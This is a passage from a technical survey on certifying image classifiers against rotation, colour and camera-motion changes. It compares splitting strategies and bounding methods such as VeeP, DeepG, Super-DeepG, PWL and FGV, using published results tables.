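| GTSRB, 4 × 256 | 0.041 | 0.104 | 0.206 | 31.53 | 33.43 |

Using ten implicit parts alone enlarged the certified angle by a factor of two to six, but it remained far below the angle at which the attack succeeded. Combining implicit and explicit splitting did much better. Certifying 46° in one direction this way takes about 92 explicit intervals of 0.5°, each split implicitly into parts 0.005° wide, with one pass for each interval. Explicit splitting alone would need over 9,000 passes to use parts of that width.

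With the combination, the MNIST and traffic-sign networks reach 90 to 99% of the attack angle, as do three further MNIST networks. The CIFAR-10 networks reach only 39% and 35%, so the paper's claim that the certified angles are close to the attack does not hold for them. Their implicit parts may have been too wide. In the run with ten parts, the certified range for CIFAR-10 consisted of parts only a few thousandths of a degree wide, about the same as the 0.005° parts in the combined run. The first MNIST network's parts in the ten-part run were about 50 times as wide.

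Training against pixel noise made the MNIST network easier to verify without making it more robust to rotation. Its single-pass result more than doubled, but the attack succeeded at a smaller angle than on the ordinary network.

A smaller experiment varied the interval size and the number of implicit parts separately, using ten images and an MNIST network with three layers of 1,024 neurons. The values are again average certified angles in degrees.

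| Explicit interval | 1 part | 5 implicit | 10 implicit | 15 implicit | 20 implicit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3° | 0.27 | 50.0 | 50.12 | 50.18 | 50.24 |
| 0.5° | 0 | 40.0 | 50.0 | 50.1 | 50.2 |
| 1.0° | 0 | 30.2 | 40.0 | 50.0 | 50.2 |
| 1.2° | 0 | 10.6 | 40.0 | 40.0 | 50.0 |
| 2.0° | 0 | 0 | 30.0 | 40.0 | 40.0 |
| 3.0° | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.9 | 30.0 |

For intervals up to about 2°, the average depends almost entirely on the width of the implicit parts. It reaches 50° when the parts are about 0.06° wide, whether they come from cutting a 0.3° interval into 5 or a 1.2° interval into 20. Parts of 0.1° give 40°, and parts of 0.2° give 30°. Narrowing the parts below 0.06° adds almost nothing. Of the settings that reach 50°, the one with the widest interval therefore takes the least computation, since 1.2° intervals need about 42 passes to cover 50° and 0.3° intervals need 167.

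The width of the whole interval starts to matter at 3°. With parts of 0.2°, the method certifies less than 1° on average in intervals that wide, compared with 30° in the narrower ones. Mohapatra and colleagues suggest the theorem may be the reason, because a single pass over a wide interval must also certify all the averages. The shared ReLU relaxations also get looser as the interval widens, and the experiment does not separate the two effects.

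The averages cluster at multiples of 10°, as they would for ten images if each was certified either to about 100° or hardly at all. An average of 50° would then mean that half the images were certified to about 100°, not that a typical image was certified to 50°. Such large angles are possible because the proofs covered only the margin over one randomly chosen rival class. The averages in the main results may also combine very high and very low values.

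### Choosing the width of the next part

Equal parts are simple but wasteful, because they must all be narrow enough for the hardest place in the range. Branch-and-bound adapts to the range by starting with all of it and halving whatever fails, but it spends a lot of time on parts that are far too wide. Kabaha and Drachsler-Cohen (2022), in *Boosting Robustness Verification of Semantic Feature Neighborhoods*, present VeeP, which predicts a good width for each part from the proofs it has already run. VeeP starts at the unchanged image and works outwards. Before each proof, it fits two curves to the latest results, where δ is the width of the part:

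margin bound: S(δ) = a + b·e^(cδ)

speed: V(δ) = k·δ·e^(−mδ)

S predicts the verifier's lower bound on the margin, so the proof should succeed where S is positive. V predicts how much of the range the verifier certifies per unit of time. If every proof takes equally long, m is 0 and V always increases with the width δ. If wider parts take longer to prove, V peaks at δ = 1/m. VeeP picks the width with the highest V among those where S is positive.

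The curves have no theoretical guarantee, but they closely matched measurements from three verifiers based on linear approximations. A wrong prediction wastes time but doesn't make the result unsound, because the verifier still has to prove every part. VeeP fits the curves using only the last two proofs and one run of the classifier at the edge of the certified range, which gives the margin for a part of zero width.

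In one example, VeeP verifies a small version of the AlexNet classifier against a brightness increase of up to 0.2 on an ImageNet photograph. It first tries two preset widths, 0.0001 and 0.001, for which the verifier's margin bounds are 1.50 and 1.38. It then uses an exponential curve to predict a width of 0.0028. The proof for that width succeeds with a bound of just 0.01, so a slightly wider part would probably have failed. The bound lost only 0.13 over the 0.001 part, so a straight line through those values would have suggested a width of about 0.012, more than four times too wide.

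The next width is 0.0025. At steps of this size, reaching 0.2 takes roughly 70 proofs. The first three proofs took almost the same time, about 32 seconds each if the paper's speeds are per second. At that rate, the whole range would take around 40 minutes.

Halving would need many more runs on the same problem. Suppose the widest provable part is 0.0028 everywhere. Cutting 0.2 into 64 gives parts of 0.0031, which fail, so branch-and-bound has to go on to 128 parts of 0.0016. By then it has made 127 failed proof attempts, which brings the total to 255 runs. Much of this extra work can be avoided without VeeP's curves by starting each part at the width that last succeeded, widening it a little after a success and halving it after a failure.

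Kabaha and Drachsler-Cohen compared the three strategies using the same verifier, GPUPoly, and layers based on Semantify-NN. Their target was the distance to the nearest misclassification found by a grid search. The table lists how much of that distance each strategy certified and how long it took, averaged over 50 images with a limit of 90 minutes per image.

| Change | Network | VeeP | Halving | Equal parts |
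|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness | MNIST, fully connected | 100%, 1.9 min | 100%, 11.5 min | 100%, 13.4 min |
| Saturation | CIFAR-10, ResNetTiny | 98%, 5.6 min | 100%, 21.0 min | 96%, 68.8 min |
| Hue | CIFAR-10, ResNetTiny | 99%, 27.5 min | 62%, 59.1 min | 77%, 48.9 min |
| Brightness | ImageNet, AlexNetTiny | 95%, 68.8 min | 59%, 87.6 min | 59%, 82.7 min |
| Hue | ImageNet, AlexNetTiny | 78%, 40.6 min | 25%, 67.4 min | 37%, 68.1 min |
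| Lightness | ImageNet, AlexNetTiny | 93%, 64.8 min | 17%, 83.4 min | 52%, 71.4 min |

On the easier problems, all three strategies verify nearly the whole range and differ mainly in time. On the harder ones, halving and equal parts run out of time. When Kabaha and Drachsler-Cohen removed the time limit for brightness and saturation on two networks, VeeP was 4.4 times as fast as halving and 10.2 times as fast as equal parts. It took 1.2 times as long as a hypothetical strategy that knows the best width in advance, so better predictions could save little more time. None of the experiments includes rotation, and the fitted curves might not describe rotation as well.

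VeeP stops when a part of a preset minimum width, 0.00001 in the experiments, fails verification. Kabaha and Drachsler-Cohen then assume that the part contains a misclassified image. The certified range is sound even if this assumption is wrong, but the claim that it is the largest possible range depends on it. The assumption is usually reasonable for brightness. A shift of 0.00001 is about 1/400 of a step on the 8-bit scale, and relaxations over so narrow a part are nearly exact. A failure there therefore means that the margin is close to zero, although it does not prove that the label changes.

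### Reusing one part's proof for another

Neighbouring parts produce similar images, and their bounds often overlap inside the network. Fischer and colleagues use this overlap to shorten later proofs. They take a region of values at a middle layer, called a template, and prove that everything in it leads to the correct label. If the bounds for a new part lie inside the template at that layer, the verifier can stop, because the template's proof already covers the remaining layers.

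To make a template for rotation, the method rotates the image to an angle in the middle of the range and finds the largest independent pixel noise that the verifier can certify around it. It then encloses the resulting values at the chosen layer in a box and shrinks the box until the verifier can certify the box by itself. Checking whether a part lies inside a box takes only two comparisons per neuron.

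The time saved depends on which layer the template is at. Bounds from different parts are more likely to fit inside a template at a later layer, but the verifier then has fewer layers left to skip. With a template at layer 2 of a seven-layer network, the speedup is at most 3.5 times, because the verifier must still pass every part through the first two layers.

Fischer and colleagues tested this on 100 MNIST images with rotations of up to 2° either way, combined with contrast changes of up to 10% and brightness changes of up to 1%.

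| Parts | Images verified | Time without reuse | Time with reuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 73% | 3.06 s | 1.87 s |
| 6 | 91% | 9.29 s | 3.81 s |
| 8 | 93% | 20.64 s | 7.48 s |
| 10 | 95% | 38.50 s | 13.38 s |

Reuse made verification 1.6 to 2.9 times as fast, and the speedup grew with the number of parts. Most of the benefit of splitting came from the first few splits. Using 10 parts instead of 6 verified only four more images per hundred but took about four times as long.

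A second test covered rotations of up to 40° either way, split into 200 parts of 0.4°. The verifier proved 82.1% of the parts but only 15% of the images, because an image passes only if all its parts are proved. If failures were spread at random, almost no image would have passed, so the failures must be concentrated in certain images or angles. Using three templates reduced the time from 11.79 to 8.34 seconds. Reuse speeds up only the parts that succeed, so it cannot raise the share of verified images here.

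### Two or more parameters

If the range of each parameter has to be split into k parts, n parameters need about k^n boxes. With 70 parts each, two parameters would need 4,900 boxes and three would need 343,000.

For brightness combined with contrast, VeeP covers the plane of the two parameters with squares. It first lays a row along the brightness axis, then adds further rows in the direction of contrast. On the ResNetTiny classifier for CIFAR-10, verifying brightness alone took 7.9 minutes on one GPU, while verifying brightness with contrast took 73.4 minutes on eight GPUs, even though the target range was smaller.

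The times in Fischer and colleagues' first test also grow much faster than the number of parts. Without reuse, 10 parts took 12.6 times as long as 4. They describe cutting only the rotation, which should have taken about 2.5 times as long. The measured growth is close to the cube of the number of parts, as expected if they had cut all three parameters.

Because of this growth, many verifiers no longer split the input of an image classifier. According to *Efficient Neural Network Verification via Order Leading Exploration of Branch-and-Bound Trees* (2025), input splitting becomes intractable for high-dimensional data such as images, and splitting ReLUs scales better. Input splitting is practical again for a composed network with only one or two parameters.

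With several parameters, one also has to decide which to cut. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (2026), a tutorial on the α,β-CROWN verifier, describes two rules. One cuts the parameter with the widest range. The other uses the linear bound to estimate which parameter affects the result most. Suppose the bound is

margin ≥ 0.5 + 8·ε_c − ε_b,

and the current box is 0.02 wide in contrast and 0.1 wide in brightness. The widest-range rule cuts brightness. But contrast can change the bound by 8 × 0.02 = 0.16 and brightness by only 0.1, so a rule based on sensitivity cuts contrast. The widest-range rule also depends on the units. If one parameter is an angle in degrees and the other is a brightness shift, it will almost always cut the angle, so one should rescale the parameters first.

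Some newer methods choose between cutting the input and cutting a neuron. In branch-and-bound, as *Closing the Loop* (2026) describes it, an input cut narrows the box, while a neuron cut fixes a ReLU as active or inactive. *BernBRS* (2026), which reasons backwards through a network from its outputs, estimates the benefit of both kinds and makes the cut that should reduce the gap most. It can also cut several neurons at once without creating every combination of cases, so five neurons produce at most 11 cases instead of 243.

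The theorem limits what splitting neurons can do in a composed network. If the perturbation layer contains only ReLUs, splitting them separates parts of the parameter range, so the verifier doesn't have to cover the averages between them. But if the verifier has enclosed each pixel between two fixed lines, as happens when rotation weights have custom linear bounds, splitting the classifier's ReLUs leaves those averages in the set, and only splitting the parameter range removes them.

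### Exact computation along a line

A change that has one parameter and is piecewise linear can be verified without relaxations. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (Sotoudeh and Thakur, 2019) presents ExactLine, an algorithm that divides a line of inputs into segments on which the network is exactly linear. It supports fully connected and convolutional layers, ReLUs, max-pooling and batch normalisation, among others.

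The method follows the line through the network one layer at a time. A weighted sum keeps each straight piece straight. At a ReLU layer, the method finds every point where a neuron's input crosses zero and cuts the line there, because each ReLU is linear on either side. At the end, every class score is linear on every piece, so the margin is lowest at one end of a piece and only the endpoints need checking.

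For example, let the margin be 0.3 − ReLU(ε) + 2·ReLU(ε − 0.5), with ε from −1 to 1. The cuts are at 0 and 0.5. The margin is 0.3 at −1, 0.3 at 0, −0.2 at 0.5 and 0.3 at 1. It is linear between these points, so the label changes at exactly 0.3 and 0.7. The classifier is wrong between those two values and right on either side.

The algorithm works for brightness, contrast, hue, saturation or lightness if only one of them changes. One can run it on the composed network, or on the plain classifier once for each straight segment of the path through pixel space. Apart from rounding, the result is the true range rather than a lower bound on it, so there is no "unknown" result to interpret.

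The amount of computation depends on the number of pieces. For each unit of hue, a hue layer adds up to one cut per coloured pixel, or about 1,000 cuts for a 32-by-32 image. Each ReLU in the classifier can then cut every existing piece again, so this kind of splitting makes most sense for small and medium networks. It does not apply to rotation, because the pixel values curve between the bends, or to changes with two parameters, which cover an area instead of a line.

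### Reading a failed part

An "unknown" result can mean either a real misclassification or loose bounds, so the first step is to search for a counterexample. With only one or two parameters, testing a few hundred evenly spaced values inside the part is usually quick. The grid that Mohapatra and colleagues used for their attack is too coarse for this, because it tests only one or two values in each part. If the search finds a misclassification, further splitting cannot certify the whole part, but it can still narrow down where the label changes.

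If the search finds no counterexample, the smallest margin it found can be used to estimate how many times a part must be halved before the proof succeeds, and so whether the part is worth pursuing. Suppose that margin is 0.3 and the verifier's lower bound is −0.4. The bound is then too low by as much as 0.7, and the proof will succeed once that gap falls below 0.3. If each halving of the part also halves the gap, two halvings are enough. If the smallest margin is only 0.01, the gap starts at 0.41 and takes six halvings to fall below 0.01, which could mean up to 64 parts.

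The next step is to halve the part and compare the new bounds with the old one. A clear improvement means the relaxations were loose and more splitting should help. One halving without improvement is not conclusive, because bounds do not always tighten steadily. Fischer and colleagues note that with their verifier, a wider range can occasionally pass when a narrower one fails. If the bound barely changes after three or four halvings, something that does not depend on the parameter is probably keeping it low, such as an extra noise input added to account for rounding. Verifying a part of zero width can confirm this. Without such extra inputs, the bound at zero width should equal the classifier's ordinary margin, and if it does not, the setup has an error.

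Another quick test based on the theorem is to average the images at the two ends of the failed part and run the classifier on the result. If the classifier mislabels this average, no single pass with a shared relaxation can certify the part, so adding implicit parts would not help and the range needs an explicit cut. If the label is correct, the test is inconclusive, because the classifier could still mislabel another average.

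Splitting also needs a stopping rule chosen before the run, because otherwise the certified range depends on how long someone was willing to wait. *BernBRS* stops when no cases are left or when it has processed a fixed number of them. VeeP uses a minimum width. For brightness, a sensible minimum is a tenth of an 8-bit step, or about 0.0004, since a camera image cannot record anything finer. Parts that reach the limit without a proof or a counterexample should be reported as undecided, with their positions and widths, and not as classifier failures, because the verifier has not shown that the classifier fails there.

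## Comparison with purpose-built bounds on transformed pixels

With tighter bounds on the rotated pixels, the range of angles can be split into fewer, wider parts. The rotation layers described so far bound each interpolation weight separately, so their bounds allow even a uniformly grey image to change as it turns. Another family of methods bounds the value of each finished pixel directly. It began in 2019 with DeepG, by Balunović and colleagues.

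### Fitting a line below and above each pixel

For a fixed image, the value of one output pixel depends only on the angle. Call it p(θ). Rotating the image gives its value at any single angle, but DeepG needs a line A·θ + B that stays below p(θ) over a whole range, as close to it as possible, and a second line above. Cohen and colleagues break the method into three steps, given here for the lower line:

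1. Compute p at a number of sampled angles. Among all lines that lie on or below every sample, choose the one with the smallest average gap. This is a small linear program for each pixel.
2. Find a number L such that the gap r(θ) = p(θ) − A·θ − B never changes by more than L per unit of angle. A number with this property is a Lipschitz constant.
3. Cut the range into short pieces. On a piece of width h, the gap cannot fall below its value at the midpoint minus L·h/2. Take the lowest of these values over all pieces and, if it is negative, lower the line by that amount.

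The third step is needed because the line may cross the true curve between two samples. DeepG keeps halving the piece with the lowest value until it is narrower than 2ε/L, where ε is a chosen tolerance.

Suppose a pixel sits at a sharp edge, and as the sampling point moves by t, its value stays at 1 from t = −0.5 to 0, then falls in a straight line to 0.5 at t = 0.5. If the samples include both ends, the best lower line is 0.75 − 0.5·t, which joins the pixel's values there. The pixel changes by at most 1 per unit of t and the line by 0.5, so the gap between them changes by at most 1.5, and L = 1.5 is safe. With ten pieces, the outermost midpoints are at −0.45 and 0.45, where the gap is 0.025. The third step gives 0.025 − 1.5 × 0.05 = −0.05, so the line drops by 0.05 even though it was already valid. With 100 pieces it drops by only 0.005.

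Real images need more pieces, but the loss can be just as small. For rotated MNIST digits, Cohen and colleagues used L = 29 per radian, or about half the pixel scale per degree. Cutting a 1° range into about 250 pieces then limits the loss to roughly 0.001, a quarter of one step on the 8-bit scale.

### What is gained by bounding the whole pixel

Suppose three neighbouring pixels in a row have brightness 0, 0.5 and 1 from left to right. As the sampling point moves by t, the output is 0.5 + 0.5·t. The three weights all change slope at t = 0, but these changes cancel in the sum. DeepG samples the sum, which is a straight line, so its lower and upper lines coincide, apart from the small shift in the third step.

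Bounding the three weights separately for t between −0.5 and 0.5 leaves a gap of 0.5. Subtracting the middle pixel's value before summing halves the gap to 0.25, but cannot reduce it further because the left-hand and right-hand weights still get separate bounds.

DeepG's advantage holds for any image. Adding up separate lines for the weights also gives one line below the pixel and one above it. DeepG chooses the best such pair, so before the shift, its average gap at the sampled angles can't be larger. This argument compares the two methods on the same range of angles, so it leaves open whether splitting the range into many narrow parts and using looser bounds would take less time.

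Bounding the final pixel value directly also helps when several changes are combined. Combining rotation with contrast multiplies two varying numbers, which ReLU layers cannot do exactly. DeepG samples the final pixel value over both parameters and fits a plane instead of a line, so the product needs no separate relaxation.

For colour changes, however, exact layers can be tighter. Purpose-built bounds let each pixel value move independently between its two lines, while a colour layer can feed several channels from the same neuron. For example, suppose the saturation of the red pixel (0.8, 0.2, 0.2) can change by up to 0.6 either way. Green and blue stay equal, and the layer computes both from the same clipped saturation. When the verifier subtracts blue from green, the shared neuron cancels and the result is exactly 0. With separate lines for the two channels, clipping leaves a gap of about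 0.08 between each channel's lines, so the difference could be anything from −0.08 to 0.08.

### Several lines per pixel

*Verification of Geometric Robustness of Neural Networks via Piecewise Linear Approximation* introduces PWL, which bounds each pixel's value with several lines from below and several from above. At any angle, the lower bound is the highest of the lower lines, and the upper bound is the lowest of the upper lines. PWL divides the range of angles into subranges and fits one line to the samples in each, but every line must bound the samples across the whole range. It then shifts the lines as DeepG does. The experiments use two lower and two upper lines per pixel.

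For a pixel whose value rises and then falls, such as p = 1 − |t| with t from −0.5 to 0.5, two upper lines fit exactly. A single upper line must be at least 1 at the peak, so it overestimates the pixel on at least one side. Extra lower lines do not help, because any line that stays below the pixel at both ends is at most 0.5 at the peak, where the true value is 1. However many lines one adds, the region between them is convex, so it still contains the averages of rotated images that can make a single pass fail.

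The PWL experiments use VENUS, a complete verifier based on mixed-integer programming. On 50 MNIST images and a convolutional network, with no splitting and a 30-minute limit, using two lines per side instead of one raised the share of images proved robust from 20% to 48% for rotation, from 18% to 50% for shearing and from 0% to 32% for translation. The average time for rotation fell from 1,447 to 1,044 seconds, because the tighter bounds saved more time than the extra constraints added.

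Using two lines instead of one helps less when the parts are narrower, because each pixel's curve is then closer to a straight line. For a CIFAR-10 rotation and shear split into four parts, DeepG had certified 54.2% of the correctly classified images. VENUS certified 65.0% with single lines and 66.0% with two. Most of the improvement over DeepG therefore came from the stronger verifier, which also used the fact that pixel values stay between 0 and 1.

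A counterexample from such a method needs checking, because the misclassified image only has to lie between the lines and may not be a transformed version of the original. This happened when VENUS checked a two-layer network against shearing. With single lines, it proved 20% of the 50 images robust and reported counterexamples for the other 80%. With two lines, it proved 26% robust, so the earlier counterexamples for at least three images could not have been real sheared images. An exact layer avoids this problem because the verifier returns the parameter value, so one can apply that change to the original image and run the classifier on the result.

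### Camera motion over a flat scene

Sampling a pixel's value requires only a way to compute it, so the approach also works for changes that would be awkward to write as layers. In *Lipschitz Optimization for Formal Verification of Homographies*, Durand, Gariel and colleagues (2026) apply it to camera movement. A homography maps one view of a flat surface, such as a traffic sign or a runway, to another. Unlike a rotation within the image, it includes perspective, which makes nearer parts of the surface look larger.

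Suppose the camera turns sideways by an angle ψ. Measure an output pixel's position from the image centre, a across and b down, and let f be the focal length in pixels. Its sampling point is

a' = f·(f·sin ψ + a·cos ψ) / (f·cos ψ − a·sin ψ)

b' = f·b / (f·cos ψ − a·sin ψ).

The division is the same obstacle that Santa Cruz and Shoukry had to remove from their runway model. Durand and colleagues can keep the division because they need only the pixel's value at sampled angles and a bound on how fast that value changes. The bound fails where the denominator reaches 0, but in their set-up this happens only at angles between 72° and 90°, far outside the ranges they test.

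The method assumes that the lens distortion is known and that nothing in the scene hides the surface or comes into view as the camera moves. If the camera turns without changing position, the surface does not have to be flat.

Durand and colleagues also rewrote PWL to run faster. For rotations of 5° within the image, the average time to compute the bounds for a CIFAR-10 image fell from 910 to 99 seconds. For 20° it fell only from 891 to 531 seconds, though the area between the lines shrank by 7%.

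The certified shares for camera motion are low. For sideways camera turns of up to 5°, the method certified 25% of MNIST images, 7% of CIFAR-10 images and no traffic sign images. The MNIST share was 76% at 1° and 0% at 10°. A classifier that judges whether a runway is visible was certified on 16% of test images for camera shifts of 10 cm and on 1% for turns of 1°.

Durand and colleagues take the traffic-sign result as evidence that those networks lack robustness. That may be right, but 178 of the traffic-sign queries timed out, and a counterexample between the bounding lines may not be an image the camera could produce. The bounds also become looser over wider ranges, so a drop in the certified share reflects both looser bounds and real misclassifications.

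### Cheap intervals and very many parts

Yang and colleagues' Fast Geometric Verifier (FGV) takes the opposite approach. It bounds each interpolation weight by an interval, adds up the intervals for each pixel, and passes the resulting pixel intervals through the network with interval arithmetic. This ignores all dependence between pixels, so the parameter range must be split into very narrow parts. For CIFAR-10 rotation, FGV uses parts 0.0002° wide. The widest pixel interval in an image is then about 0.00017, less than a twentieth of an 8-bit step.

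Each part takes very little computation, because a graphics processor (GPU) applies the same weight bounds to a whole batch of images at once.

Interval bounds grow quickly inside an ordinary network, so Yang and colleagues also train networks that keep them narrow. Their method, certified geometric training (CGT), picks a random angle θ for each batch of training images and a small range of ν on either side. It then minimises

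κ × (loss on the image rotated by θ) + (1 − κ) × (loss on the worst-case scores for θ − ν to θ + ν).

The worst-case scores combine the lower interval bound on the correct class's score with the upper bound on every other class's score. κ starts at 1, which gives ordinary training on rotated images, then falls gradually to 0.5 while ν grows from 0 to its final value. Choosing a new angle for each batch spreads the training over the whole range without computing every part of it each time.

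Yang and colleagues compared four training methods on CIFAR-10 rotations of up to 10° either way, using the same architecture and the FGV verifier for each. Certified share here means the share of all test images that the network classifies correctly and FGV proves robust against every rival class, so it cannot exceed the network's accuracy.

| Training on rotated images, with | Accuracy | Certified share |
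|---|---|---|
| nothing else | 83.7% | 0.04% |
| adversarial pixel noise (PGD) | 76.7% | 38.8% |
| interval bounds for pixel noise | 62.2% | 46.4% |
| interval bounds for rotation (CGT) | 80.5% | 63.2% |

CGT gave the highest certified share and was only about three percentage points less accurate than training on rotated images alone. On Tiny ImageNet, a set of small photographs in 200 classes, training on wider ranges of scaling raised the certified share from 9.4% to 16.5% but lowered accuracy from 28.5% to 25.2%.

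The benefit was largest for a network that predicts a car's steering angle from a camera image. With ordinary training, the certified range of steering angles under rotations of up to 2° was 180° wide on average, too wide to be useful. CGT reduced the average width to 5.4° and the average prediction error from 6.1° to 5.4°.

Yang and colleagues report that FGV is up to 42,600 times as fast as DeepG. The largest speedup was for MNIST rotations of up to 30°, where FGV certified 94.2% of images at 0.00045 seconds each and DeepG certified 86% at 19 seconds each. But each verifier ran on a different network, so the certified shares depend on the training as well as the bounds. DeepG's result also depends on how finely the rotation range is split. Cohen and colleagues got the same 86% from DeepG with 6° parts, but 98% with 1° parts, which is every test image the network classified correctly.

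### Making whole-pixel bounds fast

Super-DeepG, the method of Cohen and colleagues, keeps DeepG's three steps but rearranges them so that a GPU can process all pixels at once.

In the first step, Super-DeepG replaces the linear program with a direct search. The best lower line must touch at least one sample, because otherwise raising it would reduce the average gap. Super-DeepG therefore finds the best line through each sample and keeps the best of these. For each sample, the samples to its left set a minimum slope and those to its right set a maximum, and the best slope is one of these two limits.

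The paper's printed rule for choosing between the two limits is reversed. For a sample in the right half of the range, a smaller slope raises the line over most of the other samples, so the minimum is correct. The printed rule takes the maximum, which does not exist for the last sample because nothing lies to its right. Using the wrong limit would give looser lines, or none, but the third step would still make any valid candidate sound. The released program probably uses the correct rule, since its certified shares match or exceed DeepG's, but anyone implementing the method from the paper would need to swap the two cases.

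In the third step, Super-DeepG cuts the range into N equal pieces and checks them all in one pass, instead of repeatedly halving the worst one. If N is at least L × (width of the range) / (2ε), the result is as precise as DeepG's. This takes more computation with several parameters because the number of pieces is N raised to the number of parameters. With N = 250, two parameters need 62,500 pieces per pixel and three need 15.6 million.

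For CIFAR-10 rotations of up to 10°, split into parts of 1°, DeepG and Super-DeepG both certified 65% of images. DeepG took 2,390 seconds per image and Super-DeepG took 7.6, or 1.9 with only ten sampled angles. Part of this difference comes from hardware, because DeepG ran on an older processor and cannot use a GPU. Yang and colleagues also certified 65% of images with DeepG on the same task, but measured 78 seconds. If their settings were comparable, the speedup would be about 10 to 40 times instead of several hundred. For translation by up to one pixel in each direction, which has two parameters, both methods certified 98% of MNIST images. DeepG took 461 seconds and Super-DeepG took 1.3.

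Splitting the rotation range helped Super-DeepG more than refining its lines did. On MNIST rotation, sampling more than ten angles brought no significant gain, and raising N from 250 to 25,000 helped only marginally. Reducing the parts from 6° to 1° each raised the certified share from 86% to 98%.

Splitting also worked better than adding more lines per pixel. With 6° parts, PWL certified 91% of the same images at 28.3 seconds each, according to its published results, so its two lines per side beat Super-DeepG's one. But with 1° parts, Super-DeepG certified 98% in 0.40 seconds. The PWL paper argues against splitting because every part needs another run of the verifier. That matters when one run takes minutes, as with mixed-integer programming, but much less when a GPU can bound a part in milliseconds.

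### Fewer parts against cheaper parts

Cohen and colleagues compared Super-DeepG with FGV on networks trained with and without CGT. On the CGT networks, they adjusted the width of Super-DeepG's parts until its certified share matched FGV's, so the times are comparable. The table shows the number of parts, the certified share and the time per image. For networks trained without CGT, the rows use the FGV setting at which FGV's certified share levelled off, or the last setting before FGV ran out of memory.

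| Change | CGT training | FGV | Super-DeepG |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, rotation to 30° | Yes | 240 parts, 94.2%, 0.002 s | 30 parts, 94.3%, 0.17 s |
| CIFAR-10, rotation to 10° | Yes | 100,000 parts, 63.2%, 1.04 s | 1,600 parts, 63.1%, 0.97 s |
| Tiny ImageNet, rotation to 5° | Yes | 10,000 parts, 13.1%, 0.79 s | 125 parts, 13.0%, 1.28 s |
| MNIST, rotation to 30° | No | 24,000 parts, 70%, 2.8 s | 60 parts, 98%, 0.40 s |
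| CIFAR-10, rotation to 10° | No | 1,000,000 parts, 23%, 44 s | 20 parts, 65%, 1.90 s |
| Tiny ImageNet, rotation to 5° | No | 50,000 parts, 10%, 10–11 s | 500 parts, 18%, 3.7 s |
| Tiny ImageNet, shearing to 2% | No | 40,000 parts, 47%, 9.0 s | 133 parts, 48%, 3.2 s |

On the CGT networks, whole-pixel lines reduced the number of parts by a factor of 8 to 80, but each part took much longer. For CIFAR-10, the total time was almost the same with either method. For MNIST, FGV needed only eight times as many parts and was 85 times as fast. Tighter lines therefore save little time when verifying a network trained to keep intervals narrow.

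On networks trained without CGT, Super-DeepG certified more images in less time in every case in the table. The difference in images certified was large for the rotations but only one percentage point for shearing on Tiny ImageNet, so interval bounds do not always fail on such networks.

The 23% for CIFAR-10 is harder to explain. In exact arithmetic, interval bounds approach the true scores as the parts shrink, so FGV should eventually verify any image that Super-DeepG proves robust. Yet using 10 million parts instead of 1 million verified no more images and took 443 seconds per image. For CIFAR-10 scaling, making the parts a hundred times narrower left the share at 24%, and for shearing it levelled off at 23%. Similar limits for three different changes suggest a common cause, such as limited numerical precision or a mistake in the set-up. Cohen and colleagues don't explain the plateau. Yang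 and colleagues' 38.8% on their own noise-trained network suggests that 23% is not a general limit for intervals.

### How much this says about perturbation layers

None of these comparisons includes Semantify-NN's certified ranges for rotation. Cohen and colleagues left Semantify-NN out because, they said, the FGV paper had proved it less precise than DeepG and slower than FGV. But the FGV paper measured only the speed. Semantify-NN's algorithm took 33 seconds to compute interval bounds for a batch of 256 rotated MNIST images, while FGV's took 0.003 seconds. FGV's algorithm still took only 0.25 seconds when run without a GPU, one image at a time, so most of the speedup did not depend on the hardware.

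Yang and colleagues state that Semantify-NN is "strictly less precise" than DeepG, but they give no measurements. The argument about adding up separate lines supports this claim for rotation if both methods use the same parts. It does not show how large the difference is, or how the methods compare when each uses the number of parts that suits it best.

FGV only partly substitutes for the method of Mohapatra and colleagues, because it lacks their linear bounds and implicit splitting. Their own 2020 results cannot be compared with those of Cohen and colleagues, because they report average angles against one randomly chosen rival class, whereas Cohen and colleagues report the share of images certified against all rival classes.

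Other papers make the same criticism of layers without testing it. Estornell and colleagues describe Semantify-NN's bounds as often loose or uninformative, and the PWL paper says that placing layers before the network makes standard verifiers' approximations looser. Both claims fit the single-pass results for rotation, but they are too broad for colour. With splitting, the saturation and lightness layers verified changes close to the size at which an attack succeeded, so any other method could improve on them only a little.

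A direct test would run one classifier on the same parts with three versions of the rotation layer, one bounded operation by operation, one weight by weight and one pixel by pixel. Refaeli and colleagues ran composed networks through α,β-CROWN, a current verifier, but their layers added a fire signal or a blur, and they had no purpose-built bounds to compare against.

### A custom layer with whole-pixel lines

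The two approaches are more similar than the published comparisons suggest. Super-DeepG's custom first layer in auto_LiRPA takes the transformation parameter as input and outputs the changed image, so it is a perturbation layer. CROWN, or a faster variant with interval bounds, then bounds the rest of the network. Unlike Semantify-NN's rotation layer, which supplies a pair of lines for each weight as its relaxation, Super-DeepG's layer supplies a pair for each pixel of the changed image.

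One can build a single composed network and choose the relaxation to suit each change. Colour layers can keep their ordinary ReLUs, and rotation can use whole-pixel lines. The same code can split the range, run the verifier and check the results for both.

Whole-pixel lines require trust in additional code. If the computed L is too small, the third step may not shift a line far enough, and the verifier can then certify angles at which the classifier fails. Durand and colleagues report that PWL's search for the steepest change omits some candidate angles, which they added in their own version. They report no wrong proofs as a result, but Super-DeepG takes its L from PWL's code, so it may have inherited the omission. One can check L by measuring the slope of the pixel curves at many closely spaced angles and confirming that it never exceeds L, as Durand and colleagues did for their own constants.

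### Choosing a method

The table gives a starting point for each type of change. "Small" networks have two or three convolutional layers, like the MNIST and CIFAR-10 classifiers above, and "large" networks have five or more. "Fixed" means the network cannot be retrained.

| Change | Parameters | Network | Bounds | Splitting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness, contrast, hue, saturation or lightness | 1 | Small | Exact layers, computed exactly along the line | Follows from the method |
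| Brightness, contrast, hue, saturation or lightness | 1 | Large | Exact layers with linear bounds | Explicit parts of adaptive width |
| Brightness with contrast | 2 | Any | Exact layers with linear bounds | Both ranges |
| Rotation, shearing or scaling | 1 | Fixed, small | Whole-pixel lines (Super-DeepG) | About 1° for rotation |
| Rotation, shearing or scaling | 1 | Fixed, large | Whole-pixel lines (Super-DeepG) | Hundreds of parts |
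| Translation by fractions of a pixel | 2 | Fixed, small | Whole-pixel planes (Super-DeepG) | About 0.2 pixels each way |
| Rotation with scaling, contrast and brightness | 3 or more | Fixed, small | Whole-pixel planes (DeepG) | Few, wide parts |
| Rotation, alone or with other changes | 1 or more | Can be retrained | Intervals (FGV) with CGT | Hundreds to millions of parts |
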